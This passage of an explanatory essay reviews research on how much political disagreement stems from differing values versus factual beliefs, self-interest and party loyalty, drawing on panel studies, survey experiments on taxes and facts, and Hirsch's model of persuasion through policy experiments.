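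Evans and Neundorf suggest two reasons why their results differ from Goren's. Party loyalty may be a more independent part of Americans' identity, whereas British people who say they support a party may mostly mean that they intend to vote for it. Goren's data also cover only four years of one presidency, and few adults change party in that time, which leaves little change for values to explain.

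Research outside Britain also supports a role for values. In the Niskanen Center's *How political values and social influence drive polarization*, the political scientist Robert Lupton says that Americans have sorted themselves into parties that match their ideology since 1988, and that people with conservative views on equality and morality account for much of this. In a New Zealand study described in PsyPost's *Longitudinal study explores how ideological views reinforce political party support*, Nicole Satherley and colleagues found that views about hierarchy and authority tended to come before changes in party support. The researchers conclude that party leaders are unlikely to change people's fundamental beliefs, though the study could compare answers only from one year to the next.

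### When leaders change the policy

Parties have more influence over particular policies. In 2019 the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope published an experiment that used the fact that Donald Trump had publicly taken both sides on several issues, including the minimum wage. They could truthfully tell some people that he supported a liberal policy and others that he supported the conservative alternative. A third group heard nothing about his position.

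Many Republicans moved towards whichever position they had heard was Trump's. The effect was strongest among people who knew little about politics, strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, and people who called themselves conservative. The last group is the most surprising, because firm conservatives should have resisted the liberal policies.

The experiment shows that people adopt a leader's policies, but it doesn't show that they adopt the leader's values. A Republican who wants workers to prosper may be unsure whether a higher minimum wage would help them, and may take Trump's support as a sign that it would. He would then have changed a factual belief while keeping the same values. Others may just have wanted to show support for Trump. It is also unclear how long the effect lasted, or whether a less dominant leader would have had as much influence.

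British referendums show that voters don't always follow their party. Evans and Neundorf recall that in 1975 Labour supporters voted to stay in the European Economic Community, following the Labour government's position, although many had opposed this earlier in the campaign. In 2016 the Conservative government recommended staying in the European Union, but they report that 64 percent of its supporters voted to leave.

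*The Impact of Values on Issue Stances* (Vishwanath, 2025) directly compares how values and party relate to policy positions. Vishwanath used six American panel studies from 1992 to 2020 to run four tests on two political values, traditionalism and egalitarianism. He describes the tests in a summary for the Midwest Political Science Association.

1. When a person held more traditionalist values than at other times, they also took more traditionalist positions, for example on abortion.
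2. People's positions moved towards their earlier values.
3. When someone's values changed between the first and second interviews, their positions changed in the same direction by the third.
4. Values helped explain opinions on issues that had only recently become prominent, such as welfare reform in the 1990s and transgender policy in the 2010s.

Values passed all four tests after Vishwanath controlled for party and for whether people called themselves liberal or conservative. Their effects were at least as large as those of party or ideology. The third test is the most convincing evidence that values shape positions, because values changed before positions did. The first is weaker, since a new church or group of friends could change both at once.

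Goren's and Vishwanath's findings are compatible, because Goren asked what changes people's party and Vishwanath asked what changes their views on issues. For example, an American could become more egalitarian because of their party, then apply egalitarianism to a new issue before the party has taken a clear position on it.

Political values such as egalitarianism are fairly close to the policies they are supposed to explain. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation between changes in human values* (2025) used Schwartz's more general values instead. Values generally seemed to affect attitudes more than attitudes affected values, but the effects were small in both directions because values and attitudes were both fairly stable. The effects appeared most often for attitudes to marriage and income equality, and least often for attitudes to foreigners and euthanasia. This suggests that basic values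 help shape political attitudes, but this influence can't explain most of the disagreement between opponents.

### Moral foundations and personality

According to moral foundations theory, people's moral intuitions help determine their politics. In 2019 the political scientists Peter Hatemi, Charles Crabtree and Kevin Smith tested this with two panel studies and one nationally representative survey. They found that people's political ideology predicted their later moral foundations, and concluded that their moral judgements partly justify political views they already hold. For example, a liberal might come to value loyalty less after years of hearing conservatives appeal to it.

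Random error may explain part of this result. Two years earlier, Smith, Hatemi and three colleagues had found that people's scores on the moral foundations changed considerably from one survey to the next. If much of that change is error, ideology will look like the cause for the same reason that party loyalty did in the example above. But if the foundations themselves change that much, they are unlikely to be the stable basis of anyone's politics. Either way, the questionnaire provides only weak evidence that moral intuitions come first.

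Similar doubts have arisen about personality. Bakker, Lelkes and Malka (2021), in *Reconsidering the Link Between Self-Reported Personality Traits and Political Preferences*, found signs that personality and politics influence each other in panels from three countries. In two experiments, they also put a subtle reminder of politics at the start of a survey, and people then described their personalities in ways that fitted their politics better. The same could happen with values. A conservative who has just answered questions about immigration may be readier to say that she resembles someone who cares about tradition, which would make values and politics look more closely linked than they are.

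*A critical evaluation and research agenda for the study of psychological dispositions* (Arceneaux, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research on whether such dispositions cause political attitudes and finds little support for the idea. Many of the studies reported small effects in groups of students, and they often couldn't separate causes from consequences. The paper recommends models in which dispositions and attitudes influence each other.

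Studying children avoids some of these problems, because many don't yet have a party to adapt to. Johnston, Opertti and Keskintürk (2026), in *Values and Political Preferences in Childhood*, surveyed 228 children in North Carolina, nearly all aged 10 to 12. Each child chose between paired goals, such as having an exciting life and following the rules. More than a third said they didn't know which party they belonged to, and 70 percent didn't or couldn't say whether they were liberal or conservative.

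The children's values still predicted their political views. Children who put conformity, tradition and security ahead of novelty and independence were warmer towards Trump and the Republicans, and more conservative on issues such as abortion and guns. Children near opposite ends of this range of values differed by about 1.2 standard deviations in how they rated the candidates and parties, and by 0.45 on the issues.

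Some of this comes from parents. For the 196 children with a parent who also took part, Johnston and colleagues controlled for household income and that parent's values and politics. The difference in ratings of candidates and parties fell from 1.35 to 0.54 standard deviations, and the difference on issues fell from 0.51 to 0.35. Much of what remains could come from the other parent, school or friends. The families were also richer and better educated than average. The researchers surveyed the children only once, so they can't show that the values came first.

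Even if values guide children's first political opinions, the effect may not last. Neil Fasching, Kevin Arceneaux and Bert Bakker found only very weak and inconsistent links between childhood personality and adult ideology, according to PsyPost's *Childhood personality might not predict political ideology in adulthood, new findings suggest*. However, they studied personality, and values may be more closely connected with politics than personality is.

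### Do opponents want fundamentally different things?

Some people believe that political opponents have different goals, so no amount of evidence will reconcile them. Scott Alexander's blog post *Fundamental Value Differences Are Not That Fundamental* (2018) quotes an edited passage in which the blogger Ozy Brennan defends this view. Ozy thinks conservatives will sacrifice justice, equality and happiness to defer to unjust authority or to stop other people having sex lives that conservatives find disgusting. By Ozy's values, about half the country is evil. Ozy concludes that it makes sense to compromise where war would be worse, but also to shame conservatives for their values and teach their children different ones.

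Alexander accepts that values differ from facts and that changing someone's values may be impossible. But he doubts that people's values differ as deeply as Ozy believes, or that the differences match the division between left and right. He gives three main reasons.

The first is that people hold mixtures of the same impulses and then describe them with different principles. Two men might both do more for a sick wife than for a stranger, and both give a little money to Africa. One thinks of the donation and concludes that we should help everyone equally. The other thinks of his wife and concludes that we should put those close to us first. Their stated principles conflict, but they behave alike. Alexander says that he has never heard a supporter of equal concern for foreigners seriously propose moving most of the American health budget for the poor to clinics in Africa, and that some nationalists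 gave money after disasters abroad.

His second reason is that views lie along a continuum. A few people oppose all aid to foreigners, a few would give foreigners as much as citizens, and most are somewhere in between. If any difference makes someone an enemy, almost everyone is an enemy, including most people on one's own side.

Finally, people change their stated principles when it suits them. When the federal government opposed same-sex marriage, American conservatives wanted the decision made nationally and liberals defended states' rights. After the federal government began to support it, the two sides swapped principles. Alexander argues that about half of the liberals who now can't understand opposition to immigration had opposed it themselves ten years earlier.

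The English panel mostly supports the idea of a continuum. According to Evans and Neundorf's figures, about 55 percent of Labour supporters and 43 percent of Conservative supporters held centrist economic values. But Alexander overstates the case in suggesting that value differences need not line up with political camps. Among people with left-wing economic values, 58 percent supported Labour and 5 percent the Conservatives. Among those with right-wing values, 66 percent supported the Conservatives and 5 percent Labour.

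The reversal on states' rights doesn't show that basic values are easy to change. Liberals and conservatives changed their minds about who should decide on same-sex marriage because their views on same-sex marriage itself stayed the same. They treated states' rights as a means to an end, so the reversal shows only that not every stated principle is a basic value.

Immigration is a better example for Alexander, but poll averages for each party can't show that individuals changed their minds. Suppose two parties have 50 members each, and half of each party favours immigration. If 15 opponents move from the first party to the second, and 15 supporters move from the second to the first, support in the first party rises from 50 to 80 percent without anyone changing their view. Only a panel study can distinguish party switching from a change of opinion. Barber and Pope's experiment suggests that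 many people do change their opinions to follow a leader, while the English data suggest that some change their party instead. Alexander also admits that the poll question he uses, about immigrants' hard work and talents, is partly about facts.

The same studies give Ozy only limited support. Some political views last for decades and pass from parents to children, so one good argument is unlikely to change them. But a stable view is not necessarily fundamental, since a false belief about how people become rich can also last a lifetime. None of the panel studies tested whether the two sides would still disagree if they accepted the same facts. Immigrants and East Germans also moved slowly towards the views of the people around them, which would be surprising if their goals were fixed.

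Ozy's plan to teach opponents' children different values might partly work. East German schools taught communism, and many East Germans kept some communist preferences after the regime fell, though schooling may not be the reason. Alexander objects that winning wouldn't end the conflict, because the winners would soon find differences among themselves. For example, he and a former girlfriend agreed on nearly every political question, but she thought it good to create additional happy people and he didn't. They debated this about a dozen times without getting any closer to agreement.

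## How much political disagreement comes from beliefs, interests and group loyalty?

Beliefs, interests and group loyalty probably account for a large part of political disagreement, but nobody can put a reliable percentage on it, because all three influence people's values and are influenced by them. Some of the best American evidence concerns taxes, where views about fairness and trust in government explain much more of the gap between the parties than beliefs about economic effects do. Democrats and Republicans also disagree about many facts, but correcting their mistakes often doesn't bring their policy positions closer together.

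### Dividing a disagreement into parts

Suppose people's support for foreign aid depends on a value (how much they care about people abroad) and a belief (how well they think aid works). Both run from 0 to 10, and

*support = 4 × value + 3 × belief.*

One camp averages 8 on the value and 6 on the belief, so its support is (4 × 8) + (3 × 6) = 50. The other averages 5 and 2, so its support is (4 × 5) + (3 × 2) = 26. The camps differ by 3 points on the value, which accounts for 12 points of the 24-point gap in support (4 × 3), and by 4 points on the belief, which accounts for the other 12 (3 × 4).

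This equal division assumes that the value and the belief don't affect each other. But people who care about foreigners may be more likely to believe that aid works. If each extra point on the value raises the belief by one point, 3 of the 4 points of difference in belief come from the value. Those 3 points are worth 9 points of support, so values explain 21 of the 24 points. The influence could also run the other way. If each extra point on the belief raises the value by half a point, 2 of the 3 points of difference in the value come from the belief, and those 2 points are worth 8 points of support.

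| Assumption | Points due to values | Points due to beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither affects the other | 12 | 12 |
| Values raise beliefs | 21 | 3 |
| Beliefs raise values | 4 | 20 |

The camps' average scores are the same in all three rows, so we can't determine which row is right from a survey that records only those averages.

Another difficulty arises if values and beliefs interact. People may support aid only if they both care about people abroad and think aid works. We could then multiply the values score by the beliefs score instead of adding them. The first camp's support is 8 × 6, or 48, and the second's is 5 × 2, or 10, a gap of 38. If the second camp came to care as much as the first but kept its beliefs, its support would rise by 6 points. If it adopted the first camp's beliefs but kept its own values, its support would rise by 20. The remaining 12 points appear only when both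 change, so there is no correct way to assign them to values or beliefs.

### What explains views of taxes?

In *Understanding Tax Policy*, Stantcheva (2021) used a more elaborate version of the additive method. She surveyed about 2,800 Americans on the income tax and 2,400 on the estate tax, a tax on large fortunes when their owners die. She combined each person's policy views into an index of support for progressive taxes and measured the gap between Democrats and Republicans. She then multiplied how far the parties differ on each possible explanation by how strongly it predicts support when the other explanations stay constant.

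| Explanation | Share of income tax gap | Share of estate tax gap |
|---|---|---|
| Views on fairness and inequality | 42% | 53% |
| Trust in government | 23% | about 20% |
| Beliefs about effects on the economy | 15% | 4% |
| Unexplained | 18% | 19% |

Minor factors make up the rest. The income tax figure for economic beliefs includes 8 percent for "trickle-down" economics, the idea that tax cuts for the rich help everyone. Sixty percent of Republicans and 10 percent of Democrats thought that lower taxes on wealthy people and corporations would reduce the gap between rich and poor families more than higher taxes would. This large disagreement explains little of the dispute over taxes because, among people with similar views on fairness and government, belief in trickle-down effects made only a modest difference to support for taxes.

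Some of the measures in the table mix values and beliefs. The measure of whether inequality is a serious problem includes people's estimates of how much inequality there is. Trust in government depends partly on beliefs about whether officials waste money and partly on views about what government ought to do. If we count trust as a belief, beliefs explain 38 percent of the income tax gap, nearly as much as fairness does, but they explain only 15 percent if we count trust with fairness. Stantcheva's study is therefore good evidence that the parties aren't mainly arguing about whether taxes damage the economy, but weaker evidence that they are mainly arguing about values.

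To learn more about causes, Stantcheva showed some participants short videos. One explained how taxes can reduce inequality, and it raised support for a progressive income tax by about 23 percent of the gap between the parties. Another explained how taxes can discourage work. It convinced people that taxing high incomes does more economic harm, but it didn't significantly change their support. A third video combined both explanations and raised support by about 18 percent of the gap. The video about inequality mixed facts about incomes with the argument that a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so we can't tell which of the two changed people's minds.

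People can also find the same arguments about the estate tax persuasive and still end up on opposite sides. Sixty-one percent of respondents thought it unfair to tax the estates of wealthy parents who had worked hard, but only 32 percent thought it fair that children from wealthy families have access to better amenities. When Stantcheva made them choose between the parents' side and the children's, 58 percent chose the parents', including about half of Democrats.

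### Different pictures of the same country

In a Pew Research Center survey of 9,482 American adults, eight in ten said that Republican and Democratic voters can't agree on basic facts, let alone policies (Shearer 2025, *Most Americans say Republican and Democratic voters cannot agree on basic facts*). The share was almost the same in 2016, when Pew asked about supporters of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. Among those who saw this disagreement, 67 percent thought a major reason was that the two sides interpret the same information differently, and 53 percent thought a major reason was that they get different information.

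These are opinions about other voters, who may agree more than people think. *The Polarization of Reality* (Alesina, Miano and Stantcheva, 2020) reviews studies that measured the disagreement directly by asking Americans to estimate numbers that researchers can check.

| Question | Average answer on the left | Average answer on the right | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a child born in the poorest fifth stays there | 37.4% | 29.5% | 33.1% |
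| Chance that such a child reaches the middle fifth | 19.3% | 24.1% | 18.7% |
| Chance that such a child reaches the richest fifth | 10.5% | 12.0% | 7.8% |
| Share of immigrants who are Muslim | 20.7% | 25.2% | about 10% |

Liberals were too pessimistic about children's chances of leaving the poorest fifth and conservatives were too optimistic, each by about 4 percentage points. On the other three questions both sides erred in the same direction. The differences between the two sides were modest on these questions but much larger on a vaguer one. When asked whether everybody in the United States has a chance to succeed economically, 72 percent of right-wing respondents and 39 percent of left-wing ones agreed. Values can influence answers more when a question is vague, because people can disagree about how good the odds must be to count as "a chance".

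Both sides may accept the same fact and still draw different conclusions from it. In one experiment that Alesina and colleagues review, participants learned that poor children have little chance of rising and rich children usually stay rich. Both left-wing and right-wing participants became more pessimistic, but only those on the left became more supportive of redistribution. The researchers suggest that right-wing participants saw government as part of the problem. As in the aid example, this is an interaction, because bad news about poverty increases support for government action only among people who expect the government to help.

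In *Factual belief polarization between Democrats and Republicans*, Rekker (2024) compared disagreement about facts with disagreement about ideals. Rekker recruited 2,253 American voters online, and the 2,054 who passed a short maths test answered questions on four issues. They might be asked what share of the federal budget goes to defence, or what share should go to it. On climate change, they rated how sure they were that humans are the main cause, or how sure we would have to be to justify extensive spending and regulation.

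On climate change, the parties differed more in their beliefs than in their ideals. On income differences and defence spending, they differed about equally in both. They differed more in their ideals only on immigration, where they gave similar and fairly accurate estimates of the share of the population who are immigrants or immigrants' children. The studies that Alesina and colleagues review also found no party difference in estimates of the number of immigrants, but they found differences in beliefs about immigrants' education, unemployment and use of welfare. Rekker's single question about immigration may therefore not have measured the beliefs that divide the parties.

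One group of participants received the correct figures before giving their opinions. The corrections brought the parties' ideals closer together on income differences and defence, but didn't significantly narrow the gap between their policy positions on any of the four issues. Participants often adjusted their ideals to keep their positions. Democrats greatly overestimated the defence budget. Those who learned that it was only 11 percent of federal spending lowered their ideal to slightly below that figure, so they still wanted cuts. The typical Republican thought that action on climate change would be justified if scientists were about 75 percent sure of the human role in it. But Republicans who read that scientists were more than 99 percent sure did not become more supportive of climate policies, and many raised the level of certainty they required.

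The defence result also shows why stated ideals can mislead. Suppose a Democrat thinks defence takes 40 percent of the budget, a Republican thinks it takes 20 percent, and both name 25 percent as ideal. They seem to share a goal, but the Democrat wants a large cut and the Republican wants an increase. If people choose an ideal by adjusting up or down from what they think is spent now, their ideals partly reflect their factual mistakes.

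A correction can also change opinions without reducing disagreement, if both parties move by the same amount. In the KFF poll on foreign aid, far fewer people said the country spent too much once they learned the true figure, but a wide gap between the parties remained.

### Do people believe what they tell pollsters?

People may give survey answers that favour their party without believing them. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues tested this in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015) by offering people small payments for correct answers and for admitting that they didn't know. The payments sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. They conclude that much of the apparent disagreement about facts may not be real. They also found that Americans know little about politics but often realise it.

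Democrats and Republicans can give very different answers to a factual question without anyone lying. Suppose 60 of every 100 voters in each party don't know whether unemployment rose under a Republican president, and the other 40 do. If the unsure Democrats all guess that it rose and the unsure Republicans all guess that it didn't, the parties' answers will differ by 60 percentage points. If the survey pays people for saying "don't know", that gap may disappear.

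Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, reached a different conclusion. Their 2,700 participants each chose one of five news articles on a topic to read, then judged claims such as that millions of people voted illegally in 2016 (described in Dolan 2020, *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading*). Paying participants for correct answers reduced the divide only slightly and had no effect on which articles they chose. In a follow-up on COVID-19, *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment*, the divide also persisted when wrong answers cost participants money.

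Differences between the two sets of experiments may explain their results. Bullock and colleagues paid people for admitting ignorance, which removes guesses. Peterson and Iyengar chose claims that politicians were disputing at the time, so more people may have had firm opinions. They also let participants read an article from a source they trusted before answering. Payments can also make agreement look greater than it is, because someone who distrusts official statistics might give the official figure just to earn the money.

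The experiments suggest that surveys exaggerate disagreement about facts, but that some of it is sincere, especially on topics that parties dispute. Rekker points out that few people know the exact number of immigrants, but nearly everyone has a rough assumption about it, which may influence their political views even if they aren't confident in it.

### What bends factual beliefs?

The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues that people tend to accept claims about risk that fit the values of the groups they belong to. He calls this tendency cultural cognition. One person's opinion about climate change hardly affects the climate, but disagreeing with friends and colleagues about it can damage those relationships. People may therefore benefit from believing what those around them believe.

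Kahan and three colleagues tested whether politics affects how people interpret data, in a study of 1,111 Americans. Some participants saw the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream. Among people who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. So 75 percent of users improved, compared with 84 percent of the others, but many people conclude that the cream works because 223 is the largest number. Other participants saw similar numbers presented as the effect on crime of banning concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers usually interpreted the skin cream results correctly. On guns, they were much more likely to find the right answer if it suited their politics, and the political divide was widest among the most skilled.

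This result became famous because it suggests that education could make polarisation worse. But in 2021, Emil Persson and colleagues published a preregistered replication that found no good evidence that skill with numbers increases the bias. This makes the claim about skilled reasoners doubtful. It doesn't rule out the broader idea of cultural cognition, since people may favour convenient conclusions whatever their level of skill.

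Barron, Becker and Huck (2021), in *Motivated political reasoning*, asked more directly whether values influence factual beliefs. They surveyed 1,500 Americans on six issues, including migration, abortion and the treatment of animals. All participants judged how likely factual statements such as "Animals feel less pain than humans" were to be true. Some first said how much they agreed with related moral statements, such as that it is wrong to eat animals.

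Thinking about the moral questions moved people on the left and right towards the typical factual beliefs of their own side, without changing the average belief. The shift was nearly as large as the difference between left and right among people who hadn't seen the moral questions. Financial self-interest had no such effect. Participants in another group knew they would soon have the chance to give to charities working on the six issues. They could have saved money by adopting beliefs that made giving seem pointless, but they didn't.

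The experiment supports the second row of the table on foreign aid, in which values influence beliefs. But party loyalty could also explain the result, because a question about abortion may remind people of their party as well as their values, and participants' beliefs moved towards their party's. Some participants may also have wanted their answers to look consistent, without changing their minds.

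People can also come to disagree about facts without wanting to believe either side. In Bayesian reasoning, the standard method for updating beliefs by the rules of probability, the effect of a report depends on how reliable the reader thinks its source is. Suppose two people both think there is a 50 percent chance that a policy reduces crime, and then a newspaper reports that it does. One thinks the newspaper gets such questions right 80 percent of the time, and the other thinks it does so only 40 percent of the time. If both reason correctly, the first will become 80 percent confident that the policy reduces crime, and the second only 40 percent.

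*Fact Polarization*, by Burdea, Minozzi and Woon, measured how much people trust each side. Participants estimated how many of 100 Democrats and how many of 100 Republicans had correctly judged various statements. The two groups had been equally accurate on every statement used, but participants rated their own side about 9 percentage points more accurate than the other.

Even a 9-point difference in trust can lead to strong disagreement when people hear from several sources. A Democrat with no opinion on some question might think Democratic sources are right 65 percent of the time and Republican ones 56 percent. If five Democratic sources tell her a statement is true, five Republican sources tell her it is false, and the reports are independent, she should be 87 percent confident that it is true. A Republican with these two percentages reversed should be only 13 percent confident. Real sources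 often repeat one another, so the effect would usually be smaller.

This could explain disagreement about facts without motivated reasoning, if the difference in trust were reasonable. But Burdea and colleagues found that the best predictor of the bias was how coldly people felt towards the other party. They found little consistent evidence that it came from knowing less about that party. So people may update their beliefs sensibly given their level of trust, but with that trust depending partly on dislike.

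### Beliefs about what kind of place the world is

Some beliefs are neither values nor factual claims that are easy to check. In Scientific American's *Many Differences between Liberals and Conservatives May Boil Down to One Belief* (2023), the psychologist Jer Clifton describes nine studies of nearly 5,000 people, mostly Americans. Clifton and Nick Kerry found that political ideology was 20 times more strongly related to what they call hierarchical world belief than to the belief that the world is dangerous. Psychologists had long thought that conservatives differ from liberals mainly in seeing the world as more dangerous.

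People who score high on this belief think that the lines between categories usually reflect real and important differences, and that some things are inherently worth more than others. People who score low tend to see such lines as superficial. The belief covers plants, animals and objects as well as people. Clifton suggests it may help explain disputes over abortion, where one side sees conception as a sharp line and the other sees life developing gradually.

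Clifton distinguishes this belief from a preference for hierarchy, since a person could think that the world is full of natural ranks and regret it. But unlike an ordinary factual belief, the claim that most differences in the universe are important can't be settled by measurement, partly because "important" is a value judgement. How we classify this belief therefore affects how much of the disagreement between left and right we attribute to beliefs and how much to values.

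"Twenty times" is also a relative figure, so the relationship could still be weak. If belief in a dangerous world explained half a percent of the variation in ideology, for example, another view of the world that explained 20 times as much would still leave 90 percent unexplained. The finding is a correlation, so people may also adopt that view because of their politics.

### Material interest

The evidence that people support policies because they benefit from them is surprisingly weak. The political psychologists David Sears and Carolyn Funk reviewed the research in 1991 and concluded that self-interest usually has little effect on Americans' political attitudes. The exceptions were mostly cases where the personal stakes were large and clear. For example, smokers were more opposed to cigarette taxes, and Californian homeowners were more in favour of cutting property taxes.

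Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban argue that such studies underestimate self-interest, partly because researchers often define it as short-term financial gain. Weeden and Kurzban think people also have an interest in rules about sex, religion and discrimination that suit their way of life. For instance, someone who marries young and depends on a stable marriage may benefit if society discourages casual sex.

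The other reason is statistical. Suppose support for welfare benefits is 10 points higher among poor people than among rich people, and 7 of those points arise because poverty first makes people left-wing. A researcher who compares only rich and poor people with the same ideology will find a difference of 3 points, and may conclude that income hardly matters. Weeden and Kurzban are right that this comparison hides part of the effect of income. But ignoring ideology can exaggerate the effect, because some people earn less as a result of their values, as when a committed socialist chooses to work for a charity.

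Stantcheva's data mostly support Sears and Funk, at least on taxes. High earners were 9 percentage points less likely than low earners to say that people become rich because of advantages rather than hard work, and 5 points more likely to say that people with high incomes are entitled to keep most of their income. The differences between Democrats and Republicans on these questions were 37 and 45 points. Her comparisons of high and low earners hold party constant, so Weeden and Kurzban's objection applies. But high earners were only slightly more likely to be Republicans. Even if they were 10 points more likely, that would add only about 4 points to each gap between high and low earners.

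Other evidence suggests that self-interest matters more. Stantcheva cites Larry Bartels's finding that Americans supported the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 mainly because of how they felt about their own taxes, though the cuts mostly benefited the very wealthy. People act on what they believe their interests are. Stantcheva also describes an earlier experiment in which support for the estate tax rose sharply when people learned that only one household in 1,000 pays it. Some of them may have opposed the tax out of both self-interest and a false belief that their own families would pay it.

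### Group loyalty

Loyalty can change people's views of a policy even when they know its details. In an experiment published in 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked students to judge either a generous or a strict welfare plan. Liberal students supported the strict plan if they read that most Democrats did, and conservative students supported the generous one if they read that most Republicans did. Both groups said they had relied on the plan's details and their own political philosophy, and thought other people were more likely to follow a party.

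Studies that divide a disagreement by asking people for their reasons will overstate the role of values and understate that of loyalty if people first follow their party and then find values to justify their position. Stantcheva leaves open whether people's views on fairness determine which tax policies they support, or whether they follow party leaders and then offer fairness as a reason. The unexplained 18 or 19 percent of the party gap in her study therefore doesn't measure loyalty. Some of it may come from values or beliefs she didn't ask about, and some of the effect of loyalty may be included in the shares for fairness and trust.

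Students reading a single description in a laboratory may depend on party labels more than voters do in a real debate. *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion* (Bolsen, Druckman and Cook, 2014) describes the longstanding concern that party endorsements lead citizens to support policies they would otherwise oppose. Leeper and Slothuus (2014) review the research and argue that parties' influence varies with people's motives, how much effort they make and what information they get, particularly from competing parties. On this view, loyalty's share in political disagreement varies, and should be larger when people hear only one side or have little reason to think hard.

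Group loyalty can influence people's political views through their factual beliefs. For example, voters may take a leader's support for a policy as a sign that it would work, or trust a report because it comes from their own side.

### Why it matters what a dispute is about

When two people want different policies, it matters whether they have different goals or different beliefs about how to reach the same goal. Hirsch (2016), in *Experimentation and Persuasion in Political Organizations*, uses a mathematical model to show why. In the model, a superior and a subordinate share a goal but disagree about which policy will achieve it. The subordinate works harder on a policy he believes in, and both can learn from the results.

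Hirsch's most surprising result is that a superior may let a subordinate carry out a policy she is certain is wrong, so that its failure will persuade him. Suppose a mayor and a police chief both want less crime. The chief wants more cameras, but the mayor is sure, correctly, that cameras would achieve nothing and that foot patrols would help. Patrols would cut crime by 8 points a year if the chief believed in them, but by only 4 if he carried them out half-heartedly. If the mayor insists on patrols for three years, crime falls by 12 points, and the chief never changes his mind because he can blame the patrols for the disappointing results. If she lets him try cameras in the first year, he sees them fail and puts his full effort into patrols for the next two years, so crime falls by 16 points.

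The strategy doesn't work if their goals differ. If the chief wants cameras mainly to watch political protesters, the crime figures won't change his mind. He will still carry out patrols half-heartedly after the first year, so crime falls by 0 + 4 + 4, or 8 points. The mayor would have done better to insist from the start. In *Why political disagreements over how the world works may be easier* (2016), an article about the model, Hirsch adds that people with different goals may have a reason to sabotage an experiment. Someone who opposes a policy on principle would rather see it fail than learn that it works.

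Hirsch expects experiments to help most in areas such as policing, education and pollution control, where governments can try a policy and measure the results. They help less when failure would be disastrous (as in war), when success is hard to measure (as with civil rights), or when the situation changes too fast (as in a financial crisis). They also help only if both sides accept the measurements. If Democrats and Republicans each trust only their own side's evaluation of a new policing policy, trying it may leave them as divided as before, even if both want less crime.

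Hirsch's political example is ambiguous. Many observers thought that John Boehner, then the Republican House Speaker, let the party's Tea Party wing shut down the government to show its members that the tactic was futile. Instead, they became bolder. Hirsch suggests that they may have had a different goal from Boehner, namely winning re-election in very conservative districts, or that trying to persuade them through failure was reasonable but didn't work.
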